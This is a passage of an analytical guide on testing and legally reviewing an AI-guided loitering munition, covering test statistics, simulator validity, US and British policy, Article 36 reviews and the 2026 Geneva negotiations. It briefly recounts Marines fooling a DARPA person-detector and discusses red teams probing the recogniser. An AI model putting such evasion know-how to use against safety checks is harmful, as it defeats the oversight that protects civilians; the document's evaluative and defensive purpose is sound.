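2. Give each condition a different set of three more flights, out of the remaining seven, in which it is also on. There are 35 such sets, more than the 20 required.
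3. Switch each condition off in its other four flights.

Any two conditions are then both on in flight 1. Each is on in four flights, but not the same four, so each is on at least once while the other is off. Because they share flight 1, at least one of them is on in at most seven flights, which leaves at least one flight with both off.

Covering every triple of conditions takes more flights. There are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions out of 20 and eight ways to set each three, which makes 9,120 settings. A flight with every condition set at random misses a given setting with probability 7/8, so 69 such flights miss an average of 9,120 × (7/8)^69 ≈ 0.9 settings. Since the average is below one, some group of 69 flights must miss none, and a computer search can find smaller groups. Tests that cover every triple would include the combination that led to the attack on the lorry, provided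 someone had listed crossings, hidden tanks and long runs of high scores as conditions.

A covering design finds faults but doesn't measure how often they occur. Eight flights without a fault, if treated as random trials, would rule out only fault rates above about 31 per cent. The testers therefore also need random sampling.

Stress tests concentrate on situations that the engineers already suspect could cause failures. They can require far fewer flights than random testing if someone knows how common the situation is. Suppose a vehicle crosses in front of a tank on 1 flight in 200. If the testers stage 299 flights with such a crossing and see no wrongful attack, the rate of wrongful attacks on flights with a crossing is below 1 in 100, so crossings add less than 1 in 20,000 to the overall rate. Establishing the same limit with randomly chosen flights would take almost 60,000 of them. The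 saving depends on crossings being that rare, which might be true on a quiet road, but at a busy junction there may be one on every flight.

### From the simulator to the field

Testers can run tens of thousands of flights only in a simulator. They can also use it to stage events that would be too dangerous on a range, such as an attack beside a crowd. However, the munition's recogniser is then processing computer-generated images, including simulated dust and shadows, and it may respond differently to real scenes.

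Live trials can't fully settle whether a simulated failure rate is right. Suppose 100,000 simulated flights produce ten wrongful attacks, a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the testers then make 299 live flights without a wrongful attack. That result fits the simulated rate, but it would also have about a three in four chance of occurring if the true rate were ten times as high, at 1 in 1,000.

Comparing scores and tracks from live and simulated flights gives more information than counting failures, because one flight can supply hundreds of comparisons. After a live flight, engineers can rebuild it in the simulator with the same vehicles, light and flight path, and check whether each object gets about the same score. If real lorries average 0.60 and simulated ones 0.45, the simulator understates how often wrongful attacks would happen. Good agreement supports the simulator only for the kinds of scene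 engineers could build both live and in simulation, so assessing the crowd scene still depends partly on judgement.

If the developers trained the recogniser on simulated pictures, it may have learned details peculiar to the drawing software. If so, a test with the same software would overstate how well it recognises real objects. Testers should use different software or, better, real recordings.

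Live trials are artificial as well. Vehicles on a range follow a schedule, nobody flees, and the munition carries no live warhead when people are nearby. Testers record when the software would have attacked and count that as an attack. They have to allow for the rest of the flight being unrealistic, because a real strike would have raised smoke and sent the other vehicles off the road.

### Opponents who look for the failure

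In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people as Marines walked around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to approach it from a distance without being detected, and all of them succeeded. They used improvised tricks, some of them silly, to look and move unlike the people in the training data.

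If the eight approaches had been independent, a system able to detect even a third of such approaches would have missed all of them only about 4 per cent of the time. The Marines could share ideas, so the approaches weren't independent, but the result is still hard to attribute to luck. Testers could not have predicted it from another six days of Marines walking normally.

The formula for clean flights assumes that failures occur at random and at a steady rate. But an opponent looks for failures and repeats whatever causes them. A failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 ordinary flights could then occur in most flights within weeks. Conn and colleagues point out that using a recognition system may lead people to change their appearance and behaviour, so the system would then face different conditions from those in its tests.

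Testers can give a separate team time, information about the munition and freedom to improvise ways to fool it. A useful report states how many people tried, for how long, what they knew beforehand and what they achieved, because the exercise doesn't produce a failure rate. If two people find nothing in an afternoon, that shows little about what an army could find with months to experiment. The team should look for wrongful attacks as well as missed tanks. Retraining the recogniser to catch disguised tanks may also make it accept odd-looking lorries, so testers have to repeat the civilian trials after retraining.

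### What American and British rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and realistic testing, both during development and under operational conditions. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as anticipated against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. They must also include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. These requirements apply to every programme, including those that field weapons quickly.

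The directive gives no failure rate or confidence level, which is sensible because one number could hardly suit both a ship's missile defence and the munition. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. Instead of giving a number, it has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The Pentagon's independent testing office oversees the standards for operational tests and evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met them. A reviewer should ask which thresholds applied to the munition.

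The munition would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, because it fits none of the exceptions, such as operator-supervised defence of a base or ship. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the tests assessed performance under realistic conditions. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review. Testing is still required under a waiver, but there is one less point at which a senior official must look at the results.

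*Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual from the Pentagon's independent testing office, gives more detail. It separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth secret from the developers. This set must not repeat any example from the others, should draw on scenarios that already exist, and must include examples unlike the training data. The secrecy prevents developers from tuning the recogniser to the test, even unintentionally.

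Under the manual, testers should also allow for repeated training on the same data producing different models, and for changes when developers compress a model or convert it for other hardware. The manual lists combinatorial testing, which includes covering designs, and fuzz testing, which feeds a system large numbers of random or malformed inputs. The manual does not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, so it applies to the recogniser but not to the language-model planning assistant. The Department of Defense then published two guidebooks on testing during development, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and one on autonomous systems in September 2025.

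A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the one to consult. An assessor should check for a newer version before relying on its wording.

Fewer people now check the tests. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts to the independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that he wanted to reduce its staff by more than half and said some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking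 Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). CBS News reports that Robert Behler, who led the office in the first Trump administration, said about 30 people could not do all its work.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office also cut the number of programmes on its oversight list in 2025. In fiscal 2024 it had received $10.6 million specifically to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO asks whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that the office oversees fast-track programmes at all.

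A programme office can test well without supervision, so none of this shows that any particular weapon was poorly tested. Hegseth's concern about delay is also real, because troops may be left with a worse weapon while they wait. But programme staff who want their weapon fielded have reasons to interpret a doubtful result favourably. If the munition came through a fast-track programme, an assessor could no longer assume that an independent specialist had reviewed its test data.

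Joint Service Publication 936, Britain's November 2024 policy on AI in defence, sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Cove also quotes the wider British framework as calling for "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. A tester cannot work out from either phrase which failure rate to rule out or how many trials to run.

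### Whether testing can ever be enough

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that no feasible amount of testing can establish the reliability expected of critical aircraft software. A typical target was one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula for trials without failure, ruling out a higher rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years for one copy running day and night, or 34 years for 10,000 copies.

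They also considered the usual workaround, combining several independent versions of the software. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. But engineers would have to show that the versions are that independent, and showing it directly takes about as many hours as testing the combined system. The assumption of independence can be badly wrong, for example when three munitions vote on a target using the same recogniser.

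Testing is still useful for the munition, because few people would require a weapon to fail no more than once in a billion hours. If one failure in 1,000 flights is acceptable, 2,995 flights without a failure would support that rate, and an army could pay for them. In *From Reliability to Fit*, written for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) considers reliability an adequate standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check its answers and retrain it. Pfaff does not consider it adequate for software that predicts an enemy's intentions or drafts plans.

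That check comes too late for the munition, because nobody looks at the target between the software's decision and the strike. Pfaff also cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. After a long run of trials without failures, the officers who approve launches could stop paying attention too.

The answer depends on how bad the failure is and how many launches there will be. Most wrongful attacks might destroy an empty lorry, and a few might hit a full bus. If 1 launch in 10,000 hits a full bus, 10,000 launches will produce about one such attack. Ruling out that rate takes 29,956 failure-free flights in conditions like those in which the weapon will be used, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes ten times as many. At that level, Butler and Finelli's argument applies fully to weapons, and it gets stronger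 when opponents and terrain change faster than testers can complete the trials.

Stress tests on known weaknesses, proofs about the hand-written software, and records of similar munitions can each justify a lower estimate of the risk than the trials alone. But each relies on an assumption, such as how often vehicles cross or how similar the older munition was, and there are too few clean flights to check assumptions about events this rare. Keeping the munition away from roads that buses use lowers the risk without such an estimate. For the rarest and gravest failures, testing can therefore support using the weapon in narrow conditions, but it can't establish that the weapon is safe wherever someone may want to send it.

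### Signs of a weak test report

A reader with no access to the test data can still find many faults in a report. The following are good reasons to send one back:

- It claims "no failures" without the number of trials, or "99 per cent accurate" without defining an error. No failures in 20 flights is compatible with a rate of almost 14 per cent.
- It adds simulated flights to live ones. "10,050 clean flights" may mean 10,000 in a simulator that nobody compared with the field, and 50 real ones.
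- It leaves out flights as invalid without explaining why. If the testers made 320 flights, discarded 21 and reported 299 clean ones, a single wrongful attack among the 21 would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.5.
- It gives one average for all terrain, light and weather, or doesn't compare the test mixture with the planned use.
- It counts flights from before the last software change.
- The developers chose the test scenes, or had access to them during training.
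- The stress tests found nothing. Difficult tests usually find something, so the testers may have stopped at the edge of what the munition handles well.
- The section on opponents describes countermeasures that the designers thought of, with no attempt by anyone who wanted the munition to fail.
- It doesn't name a result that would have led the testers to reject the weapon.

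## Review the weapon's legality when its behaviour cannot be fully predicted

A good test report gives the munition's rate of wrongful attacks in stated conditions, but no treaty sets a limit for that rate. In the legal review, lawyers must decide whether and where the state may use the weapon, without knowing what any particular munition will strike.

### Who owes a review and what it covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty falls on the state, not the manufacturer, so a country that buys the munition abroad must also review it. Because the duty begins at the study stage, lawyers can ask for design changes while they are still cheap. The article leaves the procedure to each state and doesn't require anyone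 to publish the result, so outsiders rarely see a review.

Some military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined the protocol, though the United States requires reviews under its own policy. According to a United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate told the Geneva talks in September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none.

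The lawyers also have to decide which parts belong to the weapon. The description that states adopted in Geneva depends on what a combination of parts can do. Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that sensors and software which merely might contribute to an attack could therefore count as parts of the weapon and need a review under Article 36. For the munition, that could include the planning assistant that suggests where to launch it. Sari is unsure whether states intended this.

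Hours before the adoption, the group's chair explained how to read the description, according to another United Nations transcript. Only a system's capability matters, not its purpose or main function. A system still fits the description if people give it a class of targets and it chooses among them. The munition does this because it may attack any armoured vehicle in its area.

Purpose matters much more in the review itself. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that reviewers usually judge a weapon by the circumstances in which the state intends to use it. They needn't consider other circumstances, but the state needs new legal advice if its intentions change. Lawyers often call the intended use a weapon's "normal or expected use". A rifle passes this test even though a soldier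 could shoot a prisoner with it.

Under the standard, a state can make an unpredictable weapon easier to approve by describing a narrow use. That is legitimate if the armed forces will keep to the description. But suppose the army asks for approval to use the weapon only in open country, while most of the fighting is in towns and it has no other weapon of this kind. A reviewer should then treat towns as part of the expected use, even though the application excludes them.

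### The evidence a reviewer needs

Each legal question requires different facts about the munition, and a recognition score answers none of them.

| Legal question | Evidence about the munition |
|---|---|
| Can people direct it at a military objective? | Rates of wrongful attack for each kind of terrain; results of tests in which vehicles cross |
| Can people limit its effects? | Reach of the blast and fragments; reliability of the area and time limits; what happens to an unused warhead |
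| Would civilian harm be excessive? | How many people are usually near military vehicles in the intended areas |
| Can people take the required precautions? | What the operator can find out before launch; whether anyone can stop an attack |

Boothby adds that the tests must reproduce the kinds of data the system will receive and the tasks people will give it. Testers should also check whether it reliably warns its operator when bias, hacking, corrupted software or a manufacturer's fault stops it working as designed. A warning wouldn't help the munition's operator, who can't call the munition back after launch. Its software would have to hold fire by itself, and the reviewer also needs test results showing whether it does.

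Boothby also says that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform badly. Nobody can supply one for a trained recogniser, because some failures are discovered only when they happen. A realistic reviewer would ask for the list of known causes, an account of how the engineers looked for others, and the limits that prevent great harm if the system fails for an unlisted reason.

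### Weapons that people cannot direct or limit

Article 51(4) of the protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Under point (b), these include attacks with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Germany's V-2 rocket is a common example, since it often landed kilometres from its aiming point. Point (c) covers weapons whose effects "cannot be limited" as the protocol requires, which would include a disease, because it spreads from soldiers to civilians.

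Unpredictable recognition matters mainly under point (b), because the operator directs the munition by marking an area and the software then selects a vehicle. Suppose trials show wrongful attacks on no more than 1 in 1,000 flights over open country and about 1 in 20 over towns. The article doesn't specify an error rate at which a weapon can no longer be directed. Shells and bombs go astray too, and lawyers don't call them indiscriminate for that reason alone. The ban would clearly cover a munition that struck vehicles at random, but it would be hard to argue that it covers one that errs once in 1,000 flights. Whether it covers one that errs once in 20 flights is a judgement about the particular use.

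Point (c) concerns what happens after the munition has selected a vehicle. Engineers can measure how far the fragments fly, so the effects of a single strike have known physical limits. It is harder to predict who will be within that distance. The munition's rule uses only the vehicle's score, so it treats a tank beside a bus queue the same as a tank in an empty field.

An untested munition might be very accurate, and Article 51(4) doesn't classify a weapon as indiscriminate just because nobody has shown that people can direct it. But Article 36 requires the state to determine whether the weapon's use would be prohibited, and the state can't honestly make a favourable determination without evidence. Not knowing how the munition behaves is therefore a reason to withhold approval, even if it doesn't prove that the weapon is indiscriminate.

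### Precautions before a launch

Article 57 requires precautions and proportionality in every attack, including attacks with approved weapons. Planners must do everything feasible to verify targets and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians. The article also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

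The munition's operator has to do most of the verification before launch. The operator can study recent pictures of the area but can't verify a vehicle that arrives 20 minutes later. Verifying that vehicle depends on how well the recogniser works in those conditions. Predictability therefore matters legally, even though neither article uses the word.

The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to apply to this weapon, because the munition searches for half an hour with nobody able to stop it, and a school bus could arrive in that time. Lawyers for the developers might argue that nothing can "become apparent" when nobody is watching, and that gunners can't recall a shell either, but a shell is in the air for only a minute or so. If the army also owns a version with a radio link, it would have to explain why it didn't use that one.

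### Whether good test results are enough

Boothby asks whether a state may rely on a system that performs acceptably in tests when nobody knows how it turns inputs into outputs. Such a system might reach the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning could later produce disastrous results.

The case for relying on tests is strong. Article 36 concerns the use of a weapon and does not require an explanation of its inner workings. Armies approved guns by measuring where the shells fell, and a full theory of each shell's flight would have added little. If the munition has flown thousands of varied missions without a wrongful attack, an interpretation of its network's features seems a poor reason to disregard that record.

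But a record made on dry ground can hide a reliance on dust. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the recogniser relies on gun barrels and that it relies on dust. On dry ground, either kind would find 98 tanks in 100, so another thousand successes there would leave the odds unchanged. On wet ground, a recogniser that relied on barrels would still find 98 in 100, while one that relied on dust might find 10. If it finds three tanks in a row on wet ground, and the trials are independent, the odds in favour of barrels become

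(0.98 / 0.10)³ ≈ 941 to 1.

If testers suspect that dust affects the munition, three trials can settle a question that a thousand trials run without that suspicion could not. Explanations matter legally mainly because they help testers choose what to test and help the reviewer judge how far the results extend. Without an explanation, the reviewer can still approve the munition, but should approve it for a smaller range of conditions and demand more varied trials within that range.

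Boothby considers whether the law might go further and forbid autonomy whenever nobody can explain the process behind it. He points out that weapons with some of these functions already exist, and expects states fighting for survival to pursue any technology that seems to offer a significant advantage. His forecast is probably right, but it doesn't show that such weapons are lawful, since states under pressure have also used weapons that the law clearly prohibited.

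### Several systems in one decision

The output of AI systems is harder to explain when the systems are linked. Boothby asks whether engineers who can explain each system's output can also explain the combined output, and whether a combination that nobody can explain is legally acceptable.

Reviewing the munition and the planning assistant separately could miss a risk that arises when they are used together. Suppose one reviewer approves the munition for areas without civilians, and another approves the assistant as an aid to staff officers. The assistant then summarises an old report and writes that a village is empty. The operator believes it and launches the munition. Both systems have stayed within their approvals, but the munition was lawful only if no civilians were present, and the operator relied on a language model's summary to establish that.

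One remedy is to review the assistant and the munition together, with tests that run from the assistant's reports to the munition's attacks. A simpler one is to require the operator to confirm that the area is empty, using a source the assistant did not select or summarise. This check slows every launch, but it doesn't require anyone to explain how the assistant and the munition behave together.

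### Comparison with human crews

People also attack the wrong targets, and Boothby accepts that reviewers should remember this when they judge an AI system. He adds that human error probably becomes more likely as the pace of war increases. He sees the key difference as people's ability to identify, understand and learn from a human mistake, whereas they may be unable to find out in time, or at all, why an AI process failed.

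The difference is real but smaller than it looks, because people often give sincere but wrong explanations of their own mistakes, and nobody can rerun a gunner's decision with one detail changed. If the munition's images survive, engineers can rerun its decision repeatedly, including with the dust edited out. But they may not be able to explain why the score was high, and so may not know which other vehicles are in danger.

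A fair comparison also has to test people and the weapon on the same task. Suppose crews who watch live video from a drone make 3 wrongful attacks in 1,000 missions over open country and 20 in 1,000 over towns. At the rates assumed above, the munition makes at most 1 over open country and about 50 over towns. It would then be safer than the crews over open country but more dangerous over towns. The crews can also delay an attack when a family stops beside the tank.

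Human crews and autonomous weapons can have the same average error rate but distribute their errors differently. Every copy of a frozen recogniser will tend to make the same mistake, such as identifying a combine harvester as a tank, while a mistake made by one crew may not be repeated by the next. A thousand munitions using the same recogniser could therefore have a good record for most of the year and then cause a series of wrongful attacks in one week of the harvest.

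Even an accurate comparison doesn't settle the review, because the protocol contains no rule that a weapon is lawful if it makes fewer mistakes than a person would. The comparison is useful under Article 57, where planners have to choose among the means available. If a crewed drone is available and would endanger fewer civilians for the same military result, the munition's good record elsewhere doesn't justify using it instead.

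### Degrees of trust

Boothby thinks states are more likely to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree than to reject every system that reviewers do not fully trust. National policy would set a threshold for each kind of use, based on the system's function and the consequences of failure, and reviewers would apply it. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to go to war or to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and most other uses of force a high or very high score.

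The idea matches how people treat other risks, and it would force a state to commit itself before a particular weapon is reviewed. The difficulty is the scale, and Boothby himself adds the condition "if trustworthiness can be measured". A failure rate can be expressed as a number, but no agreed formula combines it with how well engineers understand the network and how much harm a failure would cause. One ministry might give a score of eight to a munition that rarely fails but whose recognition network is poorly understood, while another might give it four.

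Requiring a score of ten would in practice be a ban, because no test can show that a system never fails. A ban may well be right for nuclear weapons, but the policy should then state it explicitly. For the munition, separate requirements would be easier to check than one score: a maximum rate of wrongful attacks, a minimum range of tested conditions, and a list of suspected wrong reasons for the system's behaviour that the engineers must rule out.

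### Two findings for the munition

A review can reach one of four findings: the law prohibits the weapon in all circumstances, it prohibits some uses, it prohibits none of the intended uses, or the evidence is too thin to decide. The second finding normally leads to approval with restrictions, and it suits weapons whose behaviour is predictable in some places but not in others.

*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* supports this approach by arguing that people should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular user operates it, rather than whether it is reliable in general.

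**The review approves the weapon for open country, with restrictions.** The trials support a rate of no more than 1 wrongful attack in 1,000 flights. Few civilians are present, and they are seldom close enough to a tank in a field to be hit by fragments. The operator can also check recent pictures of the whole area shortly before launch. The known weaknesses involve farm machinery on dry ground and lorries that cross in front of tanks, so the approval excludes fields where machinery is working and roads with civilian traffic. It also excludes snow, which the trials didn't cover. Because nobody can fully explain the recogniser's scores, the approval covers only the conditions and software version tested.

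The weakest part of this reasoning is the figure. A thousand launches could still produce a wrongful attack, and a small number alone doesn't make that acceptable. The reviewer has to justify the risk with a comparison, for example by showing that the army's realistic alternative, shelling the same fields, would put more civilians at risk.

**Use in towns is prohibited.** A wrongful attack in about one flight in 20 already makes it hard to argue that the operator has done everything feasible to verify targets. The munition also can't detect people standing beside a tank, the operator can't know who will be there in 20 minutes, and nobody can cancel the attack. A better recogniser would address only the first problem. The developers would need to add at least a way to detect people nearby and a way to cancel the attack, and then repeat the trials.

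This finding means that using the munition in towns would break the rules on attacks, not that the munition is indiscriminate by nature. The words "in some circumstances" in Article 36 allow a reviewer to make this limited finding. The reviewer must also define where the approval for open country ends and the finding against use in towns begins. A farmyard with three houses isn't a town, but a tank parked there may have as many civilians nearby as one in a side street. If the trials included no farmyards, the approval for open country should exclude places with inhabited buildings.

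Boothby notes that commanders may assume the weapons they receive are lawful, within the limits stated in the review or the instructions for use. Any restrictions, such as a ban on use in towns, therefore have to reach the operator, because they have little effect if nobody at the launch site has read them.

### Whether the law should require predictability

The ICRC has sought an express ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons since 2021. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) argued that two provisions of the draft then before states put existing law into practice. One prohibited use where people could not anticipate and limit the effects, and the other required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In its view, both reflected the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It also wants a future treaty to go beyond these provisions, and its proposals include banning autonomous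 weapons that target people directly and restricting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

Tanks are military by nature, so the munition might satisfy that restriction. Because tanks have crews, its compliance with the ban on targeting people would depend on whether the final wording treated an attack on a tank as an attack on its crew. The ICRC's standard of explanation would be the greater obstacle. Use in towns would fail review under both existing law and the ICRC's approach, but the two could give different answers over open country. Under existing law, the reviewer can narrow the approval to account for a partly opaque recogniser. A treaty that prohibited weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently explain might rule out the munition altogether, unless a simple account of its effects was enough.

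Russia and the United States hold that existing law suffices. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia told delegates after the September session that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Their position has some force, since Articles 36, 51 and 57 are enough to keep the munition out of towns, but only when a reviewer works out what the articles imply about foreseeing effects, and two reviewers can reach different conclusions.

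A third group thinks the law already requires predictability without using the word. A joint statement by Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, in the United Nations transcript of the September debate, called predictability an "implicit operational necessity". The duties to take precautions and assess proportionality depend on people being able to foresee the effects of an attack. The statement nevertheless advised states to write the substance of each requirement into the relevant paragraphs instead of listing labels such as "predictable" in one place. For traceability, for example, it proposed that states keep operational logs sufficient to review what a weapon did.

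Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) summarises a paper by the lawyer Rain Liivoja that reaches a similar conclusion. Liivoja belongs to the institute that joined the Utrecht statement, so the paper and the statement are not independent. The paper's arguments for a predictability standard are that it has a basis in existing law and that engineers can assess it. Its arguments against are that the term is open-ended, that criteria are hard to set in advance, that predictability overlaps with reliability and explainability, and that being unpredictable to an enemy has military value.

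The last objection is the easiest to answer, because predictability in assessment concerns what the weapon's own users can foresee, and an army can keep its test results secret. The difficulty of setting criteria is much more serious. A reviewer can't tell from "adequately predictable" whether a rate of 1 wrongful attack in 1,000 flights is low enough, and a single number would suit some weapons and not others. A rule could instead require the state to name the rate, the conditions and the evidence, and to justify them.

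### How the Geneva wording changed

The negotiators moved between plain statements about effects and technical adjectives about the system.

| Stage | Wording on predictability |
|---|---|
| Draft of 18 December 2025 | Prohibits use if effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited"; doesn't contain the word "predictable" |
| Draft report of 7 July 2026 | Keeps that prohibition and adds a requirement that systems be "adequately predictable and reliable", with further terms on tracing and explaining what they do |
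| Chair's suggestions for the September session | Keep the requirement but drop "adequately" |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026 | Requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects; states failed to agree on "adequately predictable" |

The GGE on LAWS's December draft made its prohibition depend on "the circumstances of their use", so the munition could be lawful over fields and unlawful over a town, as in the two findings above. A separate clause covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate. The draft said that states "should" conduct legal reviews, in addition to their existing obligations, and review later changes that significantly affect targeting.

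By September the dispute was over whether to qualify the words "predictable" and "explainable" in the text. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia wanted to add "adequately" or a similar word because what matters is whether people know enough to make a lawful judgement. Singapore and Japan also wanted a qualifier, and Singapore noted that some delegations, such as the United Arab Emirates, were still asking what standard the text required. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability "cornerstones" of compliance, and Ukraine said the requirement reflected "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user wants a reliable and predictable weapon.

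The United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" were widely used technical terms but that none had a distinct legal meaning. It wanted to keep "predictable" but put "sufficiently" before it, and to merge traceability into explainability because both concern reconstructing how a system reached its output. The qualifier makes the rule more realistic, since no weapon is perfectly predictable, but it leaves the reviewer to decide what is sufficient.

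The wording on tests mattered just as much to a reviewer. Several states wanted to keep a reference to "realistic" simulations. The Utrecht statement warned that deleting "variable" before "environments" would allow tests in a narrow range of places that didn't match actual use. A munition tested only over dry fields might then meet the requirement without being tested in the conditions of most of its missions.

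According to UNODA, the chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. States adopted the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, the next day. When he presented it at the United Nations preparatory meeting, the chair said that its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the "use and anticipated effects" in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring the weapon to be predictable, because people can understand that its effects are uncertain. He mentioned prohibitions but didn't list them, so it is unclear from his account whether the report kept the ban on effects that "cannot be anticipated and limited" in those words. A reviewer should quote the ban only from the report itself, because states were still changing and renumbering paragraphs in the last days.

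According to Liivoja's October summary, the group repeatedly considered the words "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on them. Austria complained that states had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report didn't fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

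A few hours before the report was adopted, paragraph 37 still covered legal reviews. Türkiye then said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the word "must" in that and other paragraphs reflected only each state's existing obligations. It said it was ready to join the consensus, but that doing so would not mean accepting the paragraphs as settled customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. A reviewer therefore can't cite the report as proof that a state outside the protocol owes an Article 36 review.

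The Review Conference, the treaty's periodic meeting to decide its future, took up the report in November. It was planned for the 16th to the 20th, according to Travers's *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (2026), but states reached agreement only on the 21st. They agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the text would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that there was no treaty mandate because the United States and Russia opposed one. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to get a binding international test of predictability from these talks before late 2028, and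 may not get one then.

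## Limit use, re-check after changes and investigate unexpected attacks

The legal review approved the munition for open country, with restrictions on where, when and against which targets people may use it. These restrictions reduce how many chances the network has to make a mistake and how much harm a mistake would cause, but they don't change the network itself. A commander can therefore make the weapon's effects more predictable without understanding the network's scores any better.

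### What each limit changes

The approval excludes roads with civilian traffic, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the search area includes such a road, so that the munition meets 40 non-target objects an hour and wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 of them. For a 30-minute mission, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

objects per hour × hours × chance per object = 40 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.02.

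A hundred such missions produce two wrongful attacks on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86 per cent. The true figures are a little lower, because a strike on a tank ends the flight early. Even so, 0.02 wrongful attacks per mission is 20 times the rate of 1 in 1,000 flights that the review accepted for open country.

| Limit | What it changes | What it costs militarily |
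|---|---|---|
| Area | Objects met per hour | Tanks outside the area escape |
| Duration | Hours of searching | Each launch finds fewer tanks |
| Target type | Chance of a wrongful attack per object | The munition ignores some lawful targets |
| Number of attacks | The largest possible total, and hardly the chance of the first | A column of tanks takes more launches |

Suppose the commander leaves out the road, which cuts the traffic to 12 objects an hour, and shortens the flight to ten minutes. A hand-written size check also limits attacks to the heaviest vehicles, which halves the chance of a wrongful attack per object, to 0.0005. The expected number of wrongful attacks is then 12 × 1/6 × 0.0005 = 0.001, the rate the review accepted.

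Leaving out the road is more useful than shortening the flight, however. If tanks and civilian vehicles both pass at a steady rate, a flight a third as long encounters a third as many of each. The commander then needs three times as many launches to destroy the same number of tanks, so the total number of wrongful attacks stays the same. With two tanks an hour in the original area, that is one wrongful attack for every 50 tanks. If the smaller area without the road still has 1.5 tanks an hour, the rate falls to one for every 125.

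A short flight also leaves less time for the operator's knowledge of the area to go out of date. The ICRC regards every strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, much as some treaty rules on mines apply once soldiers lay them. The operator therefore has to judge at launch what the area will be like when the flight ends, and can do this better ten minutes ahead than thirty.

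A cap on the number of attacks helps mainly when errors repeat, as a frozen network's errors tend to. Suppose a larger drone carries six weapons over the same road, and its recogniser takes every harvester for a tank. If four harvesters are working in a field, the drone may destroy all four, while a cap of one attack would save three. The cap would do little against random errors, because with 0.02 expected wrongful attacks per flight, the drone would make two or more on only about one flight in 5,000. The munition can strike only once, so its commander needs a cap on launches, such as sending five and finding out what they hit before sending more.

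### Limits on target type

The choice of target type also affects whether a target is still lawful when the weapon reaches it. A tank is a military objective by nature, while a bus becomes one when it carries soldiers and stops being one when they get off. The bus may look the same on camera in both cases, and more training would not solve this because the information is missing from the image. In its August working paper, the ICRC objected that the draft report had dropped a restriction limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and asked states to restore it.

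The restriction would hamper an army whose enemy moves in ordinary trucks. The ICRC responds that a weapon built to strike soldiers' trucks is also likely to strike similar trucks full of fleeing people. The army can still attack the soldiers' trucks with weapons that a person aims.

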